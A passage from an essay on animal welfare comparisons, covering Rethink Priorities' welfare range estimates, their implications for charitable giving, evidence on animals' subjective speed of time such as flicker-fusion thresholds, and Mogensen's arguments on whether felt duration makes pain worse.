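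The project sets the human value at 1. A natural defense is that people know what pain is from their own experience, so they should hold its value fixed and treat the chicken's as uncertain. This defense works less well if people doubt not only how much a chicken feels, but also whether a human brain contains one pain's worth of suffering or many, as the theory of conscious subsystems proposes.

Fischer replies that other unlikely theories imply the opposite, since smarter animals might need less pain to keep them out of danger. He wants a method whose result isn't decided by whichever unlikely theory posits the biggest gap. That's reasonable, but it doesn't settle which unit to hold fixed, so the estimate of a third depends on a choice that the evidence about chickens can't determine.

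### Tortured Tim

Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* gives those who reject hedonism a reason not to dismiss the estimates, even though people can have knowledge, friendship and achievements that chickens can't. In its thought experiment, Tortured Tim has everything good in life apart from pleasure, but he is in the worst pain possible. If he isn't well off at that moment, his pain outweighs all his other goods combined, which limits how much those goods can add to his welfare range.

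Suppose feelings alone can move Tim's welfare between −50 and 50.

- His other goods must be worth less than 50, or they would outweigh the pain. His full range is therefore less than 150, at most 1.5 times the range from feelings alone.
- Torture might prevent him from having some goods, such as autonomy. If it removes half of them, the complete set could be worth almost 100, and his range could be up to twice as large.
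- There may also be bad things besides pain, such as being violated. If these are as bad as the other goods are good, his range could be up to three times as large.

If chickens can't have any of these other goods or bads, their estimate falls from 0.332 to about 0.11. Rethink Priorities suggests dividing the original 0.332 by ten to be cautious, which gives 0.033. That is still about 14 times a chicken's weight based on neuron count.

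Not everyone shares the intuition about Tim. In the interview *Bob Fischer on comparing the welfare of humans, chickens, pigs, octopuses, bees*, Fischer recalls that a man at one of his talks found it obvious that Tim had one of the better lives. It may also be unfair to judge knowledge and friendship at a single moment of agony, when Tim can't appreciate them, because most of their value may lie in how they shape a whole life.

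The argument also assumes that the greatest pleasure is as good as the worst pain is bad. If the worst pain is −500 and the greatest pleasure is only 50, Tim's other goods could be worth 499 without outweighing the torture. They would less than double his total range, but they would raise the value of his best possible life from 50 to 549. For someone who wants to extend human lives, that elevenfold increase matters more than the total range.

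A non-hedonist who accepts symmetry and the verdict on Tim should therefore lower the estimates by a factor of about three, perhaps ten. Someone who thinks friendship and knowledge are worth far more than any pleasure can lower them much further. But rejecting hedonism doesn't always favor humans. Some theories judge how well an individual's life goes by the standards of its species, or by the share of its desires that are satisfied. On these theories, a chicken can do as well as a person. According to *Capacity for Welfare Across Species* (2024), a review of Tatjana Višak's book of the same name, Višak challenges the prevailing view that cognitively richer species have a greater capacity for welfare.

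Unitarianism is easier to drop, because anyone who gives chickens a lower moral status can multiply the result by that status. Rethink Priorities considers hierarchies of moral status very hard to defend, although Fischer has written a book defending one.

### Do the traits measure intensity?

Even if hedonism is true, counting an animal's abilities may be a poor way to measure how intense its feelings can get. The main evidence for this comes from Fischer's own defense of the project, *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, which argues that people underestimate animals because they confuse the variety of feelings with their intensity. Losing a friend is a kind of pain that chickens may never know, but at a given moment it needn't hurt more than a broken leg. If so, it's hard to see why an animal should score lower for lacking a sophisticated ability, which might only add variety or finer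 distinctions between the same extremes.

Fischer allows that the relationship could even be reversed, since a chicken might need a stronger pain to learn to avoid a danger that people can avoid by understanding it. He also gives reasons why the two species might have equal ranges. If feelings exist to rank options, for example, their range might depend on how many options an animal can keep in mind at once, and that number may be as low as four even for people. These arguments make chickens' high score less surprising, but they also make the particular score harder to trust.

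The philosopher Heather Browning (2023) argues in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* that the same data are compatible with several conclusions about how species' welfare compares. If a pig squeals twice as loudly as a sheep after the same injury, the pig may hurt more, or pigs may squeal more at any level of pain. Researchers can't find out which by measuring more squeals. Comparing abilities such as reversal learning raises the same problem unless researchers already know how those abilities relate to the intensity of experience.

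*A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons*, a journal article by members of the project and others, explains why they still want welfare ranges. Welfare scientists usually judge an injured pig against other pigs, so they can say how bad its state is for a pig but not how it compares with a chicken's. If two animals each suffer a harm that takes up 20% of their welfare range, the harm to the one with the larger range is worse. The article proposes that a panel of experts weight the traits by how much they reveal about welfare. That would make the judgments more careful, but the experts would have no independent measure of intensity to check them against.

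The traits are also crude, since a species counts as either having parental care or not, although care differs enormously between species. Rethink Priorities accepts this and says learning more could change the results a lot, for example if a self-concept turned out to matter ten times as much as parental care. It also accepts that its literature review found few negative results, perhaps because scientists seldom publish evidence that an animal can't do something. It would lower the estimates by 25–50% to account for this, but not by 90%, because it already counts unknown traits as absent.

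The project's best reply is that rejecting its method doesn't justify going back to intuition. Forecasters can improve their intuitions by checking their predictions against events, but nobody has checked a guess about how much a chicken suffers. Fischer also describes two tempting but unsound inferences. People who can't imagine being a chicken infer that its pain must be very different from theirs, and then that it must be weaker.

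This reply supports Fischer's main conclusion, that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than ours, better than it supports any of the numbers. The 0.332 figure for chickens mostly reflects how many of the listed traits researchers have found in them. The project gives good reason to doubt that humans feel hundreds of times more intensely than chickens, but much weaker reason to prefer an estimate of a third to one of a tenth or a half.

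### What the estimates do to giving

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compared campaigns to persuade companies to stop caging hens with the best global health charities. Preventing the loss of a year of human life cost about $100. Each dollar spent on the campaigns spared about 200 hens from cages, and his rough guess was that each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better. A dollar bought 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years' worth of benefit. If a hen-year and a human year were worth the same, the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar.

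The table applies different welfare ranges to his calculation.

| Weight of a chicken | Good done by hen campaigns ÷ good done by health charities |
|---|---|
| 1 (equal to a human) | 10,000 |
| 0.332 (project's median) | 3,320 |
| 0.11 (divided by three for non-hedonic goods) | about 1,100 |
| 0.033 (divided by ten) | about 330 |
| 0.0024 (neuron count) | 24 |

By Karnofsky's figures, spending on hens does more good than spending on the health charities, even with the neuron weights. Someone who prefers the health charities also has to dispute the costs or the size of the improvement, or discount chickens for a reason other than neuron count.

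Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities $315,500 for its research on moral weight in 2021. In 2023 a critic argued that the funder should act on the results by gradually moving most of its spending on present-day causes to animals, whose share of that spending had averaged 17%. The critic estimated that cage-free campaigns were on average about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the best health charities, and would still be 100 times as cost-effective if further campaigns were a tenth as cost-effective as past ones. Someone could cancel out the factor of 1,000 by holding that pleasure and pain make up only 1% of human welfare and that human welfare counts ten times as much as an animal's. The critic thought few people would defend such views after stating them openly.

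Karnofsky had already given reasons not to base all of a funder's giving on one estimate. Under his policy of worldview diversification, a funder divides its money among several plausible sets of values and beliefs instead of giving everything to the one that currently looks best. He expected spending on hens to do either far more or far less good than giving to health charities, depending on how much animals matter, and he didn't know which. A funder that supports both keeps knowledgeable staff in each area in case it changes its mind. It can also advise donors with different values, many of whom might ignore an organization that worked only on animals.

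These are good reasons not to give everything to animals, but they don't show that 17% is the right share. The critic asked only for a majority, and pointed out that in three years the funder had given a majority of its longtermist money to reducing risks from AI, another controversial cause. The point about changing one's mind can also support funding animal work, since a funder that expects to learn more about animals has reason to build up that field now.

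Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, replied to the critic in 2023. It said it did not use Rethink Priorities' moral weights and that, by its own estimates, the gap between animal and human grants was within a factor of ten, which it considered well within the margin of error. It attributed the disagreement to three uncertain inputs, including moral weight. It set a separate standard for each area and had not decided whether the last dollar spent in each should do equal good. If it became confident in that principle and still found large differences, it expected to reallocate its money, with notice to its staff. It didn't publish its weights or give a date for doing so.

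The reply also contains a good argument against the factor of 1,000. The funder calculates that this factor implies that moving one hen to better conditions for 0.85 years is worth a year of human life, or about 1.18 DALYs per hen-year. If a hen's welfare range is 0.332 and is symmetric around neutral, taking her from her worst possible state to a neutral one would avert only 0.332 DALYs a year, and taking her to her best possible state would avert 0.664. If the funder's calculation is right, the critic can defend the factor of 1,000 only by treating extreme suffering as much worse than healthy life is good. Many people believe that, but it means giving up symmetry, one of the project's four assumptions.

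In *Weighing Animal Worth*, Jeff Kaufman suspects that few people study the moral weight of animals unless they already care about them unusually strongly, so a research group selected without regard to such concern would probably reach lower figures. He discusses an analysis in which the growing suffering of livestock outweighed the growth in human welfare. With animal weights three times lower, total welfare would be roughly flat, and with weights ten times lower, it would rise. A co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities replied that he had once valued a human year at about 300 chicken years and that the research had moved him to three. Kaufman answered that even 300 was an unusually animal-friendly starting point. He would like skeptics to work out their own weights and then investigate the disagreements with the project's researchers. Since a biased researcher can still be right, this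 would be more informative than arguing about motives.

The case for helping chickens doesn't require precise weights. Fischer says Duffy found that helping chickens still looks good if a chicken matters 3% as much as a human instead of 30%, and under several kinds of risk aversion. Shulman objects to the method, but he also favors additional spending on farmed animals over global health, because so few other funders support the best animal work. The case for helping shrimp is less secure. Because there are trillions of them, helping shrimp can look better than helping chickens in a simple expected-value calculation, but a donor who dislikes ambiguous probabilities or a high chance of making no difference may prefer human causes to shrimp.

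## Whether some animals live through more subjective time

Welfare ranges don't measure how many moments an animal experiences in an hour. Subjective speed is the amount of subjective time a mind lives through per unit of clock time, relative to a typical human. In the earlier choice between 100 hens and one human, the last row of the table gave the hens a subjective speed of 1.5. It's unclear whether any real animal's subjective speed differs from ours, and whether such a difference would matter morally is a separate question. Most of the evidence comes from flickering lights, birdsong and people in danger.

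### Boredom, memory and fast minds

Boredom doesn't seem to change people's subjective speed, even though they say that a dull afternoon drags. Other people don't appear to them to walk in slow motion, and a favorite song keeps its usual tempo. Jason Schukraft, who studied the subject for Rethink Priorities, cites a 1991 experiment in which people did the tedious task of circling numbers. The bored participants reported that time passed slowly, but they estimated the length of the task as accurately as the others.

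Memory can mislead people too. People who have to remember a complex shape during an interval later judge it to have been longer than if they only had to remember a circle. Other distortions affect only how long a particular stimulus seems to last. In *Toward understanding the role of visual hierarchy in flicker-induced time dilation*, people judged flickering displays to last longer than still ones. An unexpected picture in a series also seems to last longer than the rest, but sounds played while it is on the screen keep their normal pitch. If the viewer's whole mind had sped up, the sounds should have changed as well.

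Mogensen therefore separates judged duration from felt duration. He imagines someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes before, during and afterward that the pain lasts no more than five. She has six minutes of pain whatever she believes. He complains that almost all published psychological research on time perception is about judged duration, which makes it much less useful here than its size suggests.

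A good sense of time doesn't show that an animal has a fast mind either. *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris* tests whether bees can tell half-second visual intervals from intervals of several seconds, but a slow mind with an accurate internal clock could also tell them apart.

Writers often explain subjective speed by saying that an animal with a fast mind sees the world in slow motion. This is helpful but easy to misunderstand, because it describes what a person would notice if they suddenly acquired the animal's mind. If a bird's mind runs three times as fast as a human's, a leaf that takes two seconds to fall fills six seconds' worth of the bird's experience. The fall doesn't seem slow to the bird, because every leaf it has ever seen has fallen that way.

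For the same reason, you couldn't find out a bird's subjective speed by asking it whether time seems to pass slowly, even if it could answer. Mogensen suggests first finding out what changes in people's minds when time seems to pass unusually slowly, and then asking whether the normal level of that thing differs between species. But several things might change, and they may not change together.

### Schukraft's thirteen measures

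Schukraft's report, published in July 2020, collects 13 measures that might go along with subjective speed. He sorts them into three groups.

The neurological measures concern how fast signals travel through the brain. This speed depends on the distance between neurons, the time a signal takes to cross from one neuron to the next, and the thickness and insulation of nerve fibers. Parrots and songbirds have tightly packed neurons, while those of elephants and whales are far apart. But signaling speed also varies within a single brain, and human nerve fibers carry signals at about 0.5 to 120 meters per second.

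The behavioral measures concern how fast an animal responds. The smallest land mammals react about 17 times faster than the largest, but they also move faster. Relative to the speed of their movements, the largest mammals' delays are only about twice as long as those of the smallest. Many quick reactions also happen without conscious experience. You pull your hand off a hot stove before you feel the pain, because the spinal cord handles the reflex.

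Schukraft would prefer to compare conscious decisions. One candidate is the attentional blink, a brief lapse in attention after a person notices something. If a second target appears about 300 milliseconds after the first, people often miss it, though they usually catch one that appears after 100 or 700 milliseconds. If other animals recover sooner, that would be better evidence of more subjective time than a fast startle reflex is.

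A newer experiment on crows is a step in this direction. *Crows Can Make Decisions Based on Visual Information at Lightning Speed* (Bassi, 2026) reports that two crows judged whether dots on a screen were moving left or right, while other dots moved at random, roughly twice as fast as people do. The task requires weighing evidence, so this isn't a mere reflex. But an animal can decide faster by accepting more mistakes or by needing fewer steps to reach a decision, and neither would give it more experience per second.

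The last group measures temporal resolution, or how finely the senses divide up time. Songbirds' hearing divides time three to five times more finely than ours, and a white-beaked dolphin's does so about ten times more finely. Honeybees can use a six-millisecond gap between two smells to tell their sources apart.

Birdsong is probably the most interesting case, because songbirds seem to produce and hear it consciously. The sound wave in a zebra finch's contact call repeats every 1.5 to 2 milliseconds, which is faster than most estimates of what human hearing can resolve. Perhaps finches need a faster mind to follow each other's calls, but Schukraft himself gives a good reason for doubt. A fluent speaker can follow rapid speech that a learner can't, and nobody thinks time passes differently for them. Finches may likewise just be skilled at hearing each other's calls.

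From all this he estimates that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans. He expects subjective speeds across the animal kingdom to span at most a factor of 100, with humans near the middle, so an animal would be unlikely to have more than ten times our speed or less than a tenth of it.

Schukraft puts the chance that morally relevant differences exist at about 70%. By this he means that some animals spend at least half their waking lives at a speed at least twice that of some other animals. This is a fairly modest claim, because it would be true if bees were twice as fast as turtles while hens, pigs and people were all alike. The 70% is therefore not the chance that songbirds and bees fall in the range of 2 to 10. He also thought that new experiments could move the figure below 50% or above 90%.

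### Flickering lights

Scientists have studied one of the 13 measures, critical flicker-fusion frequency (CFF), in far more species than the others. CFF is the rate at which a flashing light, as it speeds up, starts to look steady instead of like separate flashes. It is measured in flashes per second, or hertz (Hz).

Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, Schukraft's companion report, describes two ways to measure this frequency in animals. In the behavioral method, researchers train an animal to respond to flicker. Chickens, for example, get food when they choose correctly between a flickering window and a steady one. The researchers raise the flicker rate until the birds can no longer tell the windows apart. In the other method, researchers record the retina's electrical response to a flashing light. The behavioral method often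 gives lower figures, which makes sense if the retina can respond to flicker that the animal doesn't notice. It is also more relevant here because it depends on what the animal perceives.

The simplest way to turn these thresholds into subjective speeds is to divide by the human figure:

**naive subjective speed = animal's CFF ÷ human CFF**

| Animal | CFF (Hz) | Naive subjective speed | Subjective time in one clock hour |
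|---|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 0.25 | 15 minutes |
| Human | about 60 | 1 | 1 hour |
| Chicken | 87 | 1.45 | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 | 2.4 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200–350 | 3.3–5.8 | 3 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |

Rethink Priorities' *Research summary* suggests that if people could see the world as a leatherback does, it might look four times as fast, which matches the ratio in the table. Smithsonian Magazine's *Flies, Chipmunks and Other Tiny Creatures See the World in Slow Motion* reports that flies can perceive visual stimuli four times faster than humans can.

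*Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (2013), by Kevin Healy and colleagues, compared vertebrates and found that small animals with fast metabolisms tend to have higher thresholds. An animal's way of life also matters. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (2016), by Boström and colleagues, used Healy's results to predict the pied flycatcher's threshold from its weight and metabolism. The prediction was 95 Hz, but the actual threshold is about 50% higher. The flycatcher catches insects, so it has an obvious use for faster vision.

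The largest comparison so far, published in February 2026 by Clinton Haarlem, Healy and their colleagues, covered 237 species. The University of Galway's *Fast-paced lives demand faster vision* reports that flying animals have thresholds about twice as high as other animals, and that predators that chase fast prey have higher thresholds than animals that eat slow or stationary food. Animals active in bright light generally see faster than those in darkness or deep water. The escolar, a deep-sea fish, can distinguish fewer than ten flashes a second, and deep-sea isopods, which are crustaceans, only a couple.

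These patterns support the view that evolution favors fast vision only where an animal can use it, because processing information quickly takes energy. To argue for a link between fast vision and subjective speed, Schukraft adds that if an animal has to make conscious decisions about fast events, evolution should tend to speed up its experience as well as its vision.

That step is much more plausible for some animals than for others. A golden-mantled ground squirrel, with a threshold of about 120 Hz, has to judge whether a predator has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow and which alarm call to give. A tsetse fly has a threshold of 145 Hz, but its behavior is probably much more hardwired, so it might gain little from extra time to think. The squirrel's lower threshold could therefore be better evidence of a fast mind.

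### Why the conversion may fail

Even the human figure in the table is uncertain. *Critical flicker fusion frequency* reports human thresholds from about 10 to 90 Hz, depending on the equipment and method, and puts normal adults at around 35 to 40 Hz. If the right comparison is 40 Hz instead of 60, the flycatcher's naive speed rises from 2.4 to about 3.7 with no change in the flycatcher data. The animal figures are uncertain too. *Temporal vision*, a review, criticizes much of the research for not properly documenting light level or temperature, both of which affect the result.

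The most extreme thresholds are hard to believe as measures of subjective speed. In the systematic review *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, the lowest threshold is a snail's, at 0.57 Hz. Dividing that by 60 would give the snail 34 seconds of subjective time in an hour, about a tenth of Schukraft's lower limit. The highest is a beetle's, at 300–500 Hz, though the scientists who measured it acknowledged that their figure wasn't accurate.

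Limiting the ratios to ordinary animals in good light might not make them reliable, because thresholds can differ even within one animal. *Photoreceptor physiology of two species of crab spiders* reports that in *Xysticus cristatus*, one pair of eyes stops registering flicker at around 25 Hz and another pair at just above 10 Hz. The spider presumably experiences time at only one rate, so the two thresholds can't both indicate that rate.

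People's thresholds also fall in dim light, yet time doesn't slow down when you enter a dark room. Schukraft answers that the maximum threshold stays the same, and perhaps only the maximum reflects subjective speed. That's possible, but then the visual system can run well below its limit without any change in subjective speed, which weakens the reason to expect a connection. Haarlem's doctoral thesis adds that thresholds, maximum or not, vary substantially between healthy people and stay stable in each person. If the conversion were right, someone with a threshold of 60 Hz would live through 20% more subjective time every day than a friend with one of 50 Hz. That is a surprising conclusion to draw from an eye test, though it doesn't refute the conversion, because neither of them would notice the difference.

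Flicker is also a poor guide to subjective speed in animals that rely mainly on other senses. A bat hunts by echo, so slow vision would be little evidence of a slow mind. Schukraft accepts most of these limits. He gives about a 40% chance that CFF roughly tracks subjective speed, and only for animals that live in bright places, depend heavily on vision and behave flexibly. Even then, doubling the threshold might not double the speed.

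The most fundamental criticism appeared in June 2026. Ishan Singhal, Jonathan Birch and Anil Seth proposed that each species has a "timescape," which LSE's *New paper explores how animals experience time* (2026) explains as the characteristic way it organizes, integrates and revises what it perceives over time. They think flicker thresholds are uninformative about this even in humans. According to The Debrief's *Scientists Say ‘Timescapes’ Could Unlock the Mystery Behind Non-Human Perception of Time*, they want researchers to compare five things instead:

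- how an animal combines inputs into a single moment
- how new input changes what it has just perceived
- how long its attention stays on one thing
- how long a perception lasts after its cause has gone
- how long it takes for one perception to give way to another

Members of a single species can perform very differently on tests of these. If a bee is fast in one respect and slow in another, there may be no single number by which to multiply its time. This is a more serious problem than measurement error, because better measurements wouldn't remove it.

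The data in the two 2026 papers are compatible. Haarlem's team has strong evidence that ecology shapes the speed of vision. But the university claimed in its announcement that animals "experience time itself at dramatically different speeds," which a flicker test can't establish.

### Time in danger

The most vivid reports of time slowing down come from people who thought they were about to die. One student who lost control of the steering at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though he knew it took only seconds. If such reports are literally true, the speed of subjective experience can vary within a person, and it would be odd if it didn't also vary between species.

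In 2007 Chess Stetson and colleagues tested this on people in a frightening free fall. If the whole mind speeds up in danger, people who are falling should be able to see rapid changes that normally blur together. The researchers found no such improvement, although people's estimates of how long the fall lasted did increase. They suggested that fear creates denser memories, and that people later mistake the extra detail for extra time.

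Mogensen describes another possible explanation besides memory. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips think that in an emergency people's thoughts speed up while their perception doesn't, so the car seems slow compared with everything going through the driver's head. Most of the survivors in an earlier study reported faster thinking. The free-fall result is compatible with their view, since the experiment tested vision and not thought.

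On either explanation, the result is a problem for a popular comparison. The *Research summary* suggests that a zebra finch might normally experience time as a person does during a car crash. But much of the evidence about birds is that their senses have unusually fine temporal resolution, which people in free fall turned out not to have. A high flicker threshold therefore isn't evidence that birds always experience time as people do in a crash. Anyone who thinks birds' experience is fast has to say that it is fast in some other way.

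### Does experience come in frames?

Experience may consist of separate frames, like a film, with fast minds having more of them per second. The biologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed this in the 19th century. It would give subjective speed a clear meaning, and some evidence suggests that human perception works in steps.

In films, a turning wheel can seem to spin backward because the camera catches it just short of a full rotation each time. Some people see the same illusion when they look directly at a spinning disk in constant light, which suggests that vision also samples a scene at intervals.

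Michael Herzog and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2020. They showed people a stream of vertical lines, some of which had a small sideways offset. Two opposite offsets cancel out in experience if they occur within 450 milliseconds of each other. The researchers then used three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. If the brain continually combined everything from the last 450 milliseconds, the second and third offsets should also have interacted, since they were only 160 milliseconds apart. But only the first and second canceled. The brain seems to have finished one window at around 450 milliseconds and started another.

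Other researchers connect the frames to alpha waves, a brain rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second. People with slower alpha waves are worse at distinguishing events that are close together in time. In another experiment, speeding up or slowing down these waves with a weak electric current changed people's judgments of how long something lasted. This is suggestive, but felt duration might have stayed the same while the judgments changed.

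Mogensen points out that consciousness could update in steps without gaps, just as a screen can hold one image until the next replaces it. A bigger problem for comparing species is that experiments give very different lengths for a human frame. A flicker threshold of 60 Hz would suggest about 17 milliseconds, an alpha wave about 100, and Herzog's windows 450. A bee's retina could be much faster than ours, yet its longer processing windows could still last as long as ours.

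*What is it like to be a lizard?* uses an even longer unit, the time an animal holds its gaze before looking elsewhere. It gives an average "perceptual frame" of 6.5 seconds for a water monitor and 1.7 seconds for a sea eagle, which would make the eagle nearly four times as fast. This probably measures attention more than subjective speed, since someone who stares at a painting for a minute has many experiences in that minute.

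### A different order of animals

If flicker thresholds track subjective speed, ranking animals by that speed gives a very different order from ranking them by brain size. For humans, chickens and honeybees, the order is reversed.

| | Neurons | Rank by neurons | CFF (Hz) | Rank by CFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 billion | 1 | 60 | 3 |
| Chicken | 200 million | 2 | 87 | 2 |
| Honeybee | 960,000 | 3 | 200 | 1 |

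Small brains aren't generally fast. About two-thirds of the species in Schukraft's collection have lower thresholds than humans, including trout at 27 Hz and cockroaches at 42. He thinks measures of speed and brain size are weakly related, if at all. Closely related species can also differ widely. Salmon reach 72 Hz and tuna 80, but swordfish reach only 22. Anyone who uses speed to compare animals therefore can't treat fish or insects as a single group.

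The ranking also doesn't show how unequal the gaps are. A human has about 83,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee, but the honeybee's threshold is only about 3.3 times as high as a human's.

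## Whether a pain that feels longer is worse

Even if honeybees experience three times as much subjective time per hour as people, concluding that an hour of pain is three times as bad for a bee requires a moral claim. The philosopher Bostrom and the AI theorist Yudkowsky proposed this claim in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) as the principle of subjective rate of time. It holds that subjective duration is what counts whenever the length of an experience matters for its own sake.

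Their example is an upload, a human mind copied from a brain into software, that runs 1,000 times faster than the original. It experiences about 17 minutes of subjective time in each second of clock time. If a court sentenced the upload to four years in prison, it would serve 4,000 subjective years if the court meant calendar years, but only about a day and a half by the calendar if the court meant subjective years. If the upload and a human are both in pain, the principle implies that relieving the upload's pain is more urgent, because each second of delay means more subjective time in pain for the upload.

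Bostrom and Yudkowsky state the principle without arguing for it. Bostrom (2006), in *Desire, time and ethical weight*, had similarly claimed that the ethical weight of a desire depends on how long it lasts in subjective time. But a woman who wants her children to be happy doesn't seem to have a weightier desire just because her mind runs twice as fast. The principle is more plausible for pain, which seems to be bad because of how it feels.

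The principle could also change how people weigh good and bad within a human life. People say time drags when they are in pain and flies when they are enjoying themselves. If ten minutes of pain feel like 12 and ten minutes of equally intense pleasure feel like 8, the pain counts for one and a half times as much under the principle. Mogensen notes that this would explain why some philosophers think suffering outweighs happiness of the same intensity and length. The explanation works only if these reports describe felt duration rather than judged duration.

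### The analogy with intensity

Schukraft argues in his report for Rethink Priorities that, of two equally intense pains, the one that feels longer is worse. The same electric shock can hurt one person more than another, and its moral importance depends on how much it hurts rather than on the strength of the current. He sees no reason to treat duration differently, so he measures the amount of suffering by multiplying felt intensity by felt duration.

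Mogensen replies in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a forum post that summarizes his paper. Suppose you touch a hot stove for one second and the burn hurts for ten minutes. The strength of the pain matters more than the temperature of the stove, just as the ten minutes of pain matter more than the second of contact. But those ten minutes are measured by the clock. A true parallel to felt duration would be how intense the pain seems, as opposed to how intense it is, and Mogensen doubts that this distinction makes sense.

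This defeats the analogy, but it doesn't show that felt duration is irrelevant. Schukraft could answer that a pain's felt length, like its intensity, is part of what the pain is like, but he would then have to explain which part.

### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen's paper tests whether anyone can give such an explanation. His argument has roughly these premises:

1. People have no clear intuitive grasp of felt duration, so they should judge its importance by looking at theories of what it is.
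2. The two most attractive theories identify it with the speed of thought relative to outside events, or with the number of frames that make up an experience.
3. The relative speed of someone's thoughts doesn't in itself make a pain worse.
4. The number of frames doesn't in itself make a pain worse either.
5. Nothing else gives us good reason to think that felt duration matters, including thought experiments about simulated minds.

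Mogensen concludes that people who think felt duration matters in itself, with everything else held fixed, including the pain's intensity and its length by the clock, now have to show why. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about how long a pain lasts, but they will all agree on how much time passes on an ideal clock that travels with the sufferer, so relativity doesn't prevent us from holding clock time fixed. Mogensen doesn't claim to have proved that clock time is the right measure.

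The first premise is plausible. Psychologists complain that when people report that time flew by, they have often only noticed that it is later than they thought. In *Subjective Duration*, Lee (2013) goes further and denies that a long stretch of experience has any felt length of its own. On his view, a five-minute pain feels long only in that it seems, looking back, to have lasted a long time. Part of his evidence is that illusions of duration, like the one with the unexpected picture, can affect one sense without the others.

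Lee also gives one of the clearest cases for the principle. You have to choose between two one-hour sessions of pain with the same constant intensity. In one, everything in your brain will run twice as fast, so the hour will be just like two ordinary hours of that pain. Lee says the common-sense choice is the other session. He accepts that his own theory makes this choice hard to justify, and that it may require people to give up a very natural way of measuring how much pain someone has been through.

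#### Speed of thought

The first theory, which Arstila and Phillips apply to car crashes, is that time seems to slow down when people's thoughts speed up relative to outside events.

Suppose two patients have equally intense toothaches for ten minutes, but one patient's thoughts race, so the ten minutes feel longer to her. Mogensen finds it intuitive that her toothache is no worse for that reason alone. Racing thoughts might make her dwell on the pain or expect the worst, which might make the pain more intense. Her toothache would then be worse because of its intensity, not because it feels longer.

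One could object that a description of pain in terms of nerve cells also fails to move people, yet nobody infers that pain doesn't matter. Mogensen replies that it's controversial whether pain is nothing more than activity in nerve cells, and that we know from our own experience that pain matters. By contrast, he argues, the theory of felt duration is already stated in terms of what people can notice in their own minds, so it hasn't left out the part we care about.

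He also thinks the theory causes trouble for comparisons between species. Nobody has a unit for the amount of conscious thought. Asking whether a bee thinks more per second than a person may be like asking whether more electric charge passes through a wire than water through a pipe. If felt duration depends on the amount of thought, and the badness of pain depends on felt duration, then there may be no answer to how much worse the bee's pain is.

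Mogensen's view that racing thoughts don't make a toothache worse is convincing, but in his example only the thoughts speed up. In Lee's choice, and in the case of a fast upload, the processes that produce the pain speed up too. Someone who agrees with Mogensen about the toothache can still believe that this makes the pain worse.

#### Number of frames

The second theory assumes that experience comes in separate frames. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme proposes that each frame takes up one unit of subjective time, so an event feels longer when someone's experience of it contains more frames. If a frame of pain is the smallest unit of pain, it seems natural to measure pain by counting frames.

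Mogensen objects that even if our experience comes in frames, another mind's could be continuous. If a minute of pain in such a mind contains no frames, the pain counts for nothing. If it contains infinitely many, so does a second or a year, and counting frames can't show that the year is worse. If an unbroken stretch of experience counts as one frame, eight hours of pain is no worse for this mind than one second. None of these answers is acceptable, so frames can't be the basic unit for measuring every mind's pain, and anyone who counts frames has to explain why dividing a pain into more of them would make it worse. Mogensen considers two explanations.

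The first explanation assumes that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain switches rapidly between 8 and 2. A fast mind feels both levels, so the average badness is (64 + 4) ÷ 2 = 34. A slow mind blurs them into a steady 5, with a badness of 25, so the pain is 36% worse for the fast mind. But nobody knows whether slower minds average their pains. The explanation also doesn't apply to a pain that never varies, because a constant intensity of 5 has a badness of 25 for both minds, however many frames each one has.

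The second explanation assumes moments of unconsciousness between the frames, too brief to notice. Suppose each burst of pain lasts 20 milliseconds and is followed by a gap of 20 milliseconds, so pain fills half of every second. If the bursts come twice as often and don't get shorter, pain fills the whole second, which is surely worse.

However, a higher frame rate can't add any more pain once the gaps between bursts are gone. If a burst lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap lasts *y*, a higher frame rate can make the pain at most 1 + *y*/*x* times as bad, which is twice as bad in this example. For a digital mind's pain to be a million times as bad, ordinary pain would have to fill only about a millionth of the time we think it does. The bursts might also get shorter as they become more frequent, in which case there would be no extra pain. Most importantly, this explanation makes the pain worse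 because it fills more clock time, so it doesn't support the view that felt duration matters in itself.

### One mind at two speeds

For many people, the most persuasive reason to care about subjective time comes from computer simulations. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record the brain activity of a woman named Simone in full detail throughout her life. After she dies, people use the recording to simulate her life on a computer, and we assume the simulation is conscious. They run it several times at different speeds, and each copy of Simone has exactly the same experiences in the same order. One run finishes in less than an hour and another takes decades.

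It seems obvious that these lives are equally good for the copies, at least as far as their feelings go. If so, clock time can't be the right measure of pain and pleasure. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters, assuming that Simone lived for 80 years and spent one hour in agony.

| Speed of the simulation | Length of her life by the clock | Length of the agony by the clock | Badness of the agony, by clock time | Badness, by subjective time |
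|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 160 years | 2 hours | 2 | 1 |
| Normal | 80 years | 1 hour | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 29 days | 3.6 seconds | 0.001 | 1 |
| 700,000 times | 1 hour | 5 milliseconds | 0.0000014 | 1 |

Someone who measures pain by clock time has to accept the fourth column. On this view, a researcher worried about Simone's agony could prevent almost all of the harm by using a faster computer, although no copy of Simone would notice the difference. Running the fastest simulation 700,000 times in a row would be only as bad as running the normal one once.

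Mogensen agrees that if the copies' lives are equally good, subjective time is a plausible explanation. But he denies that we have good reason to believe they are equally good, and examines two arguments that they are.

#### Experiences that nobody can tell apart

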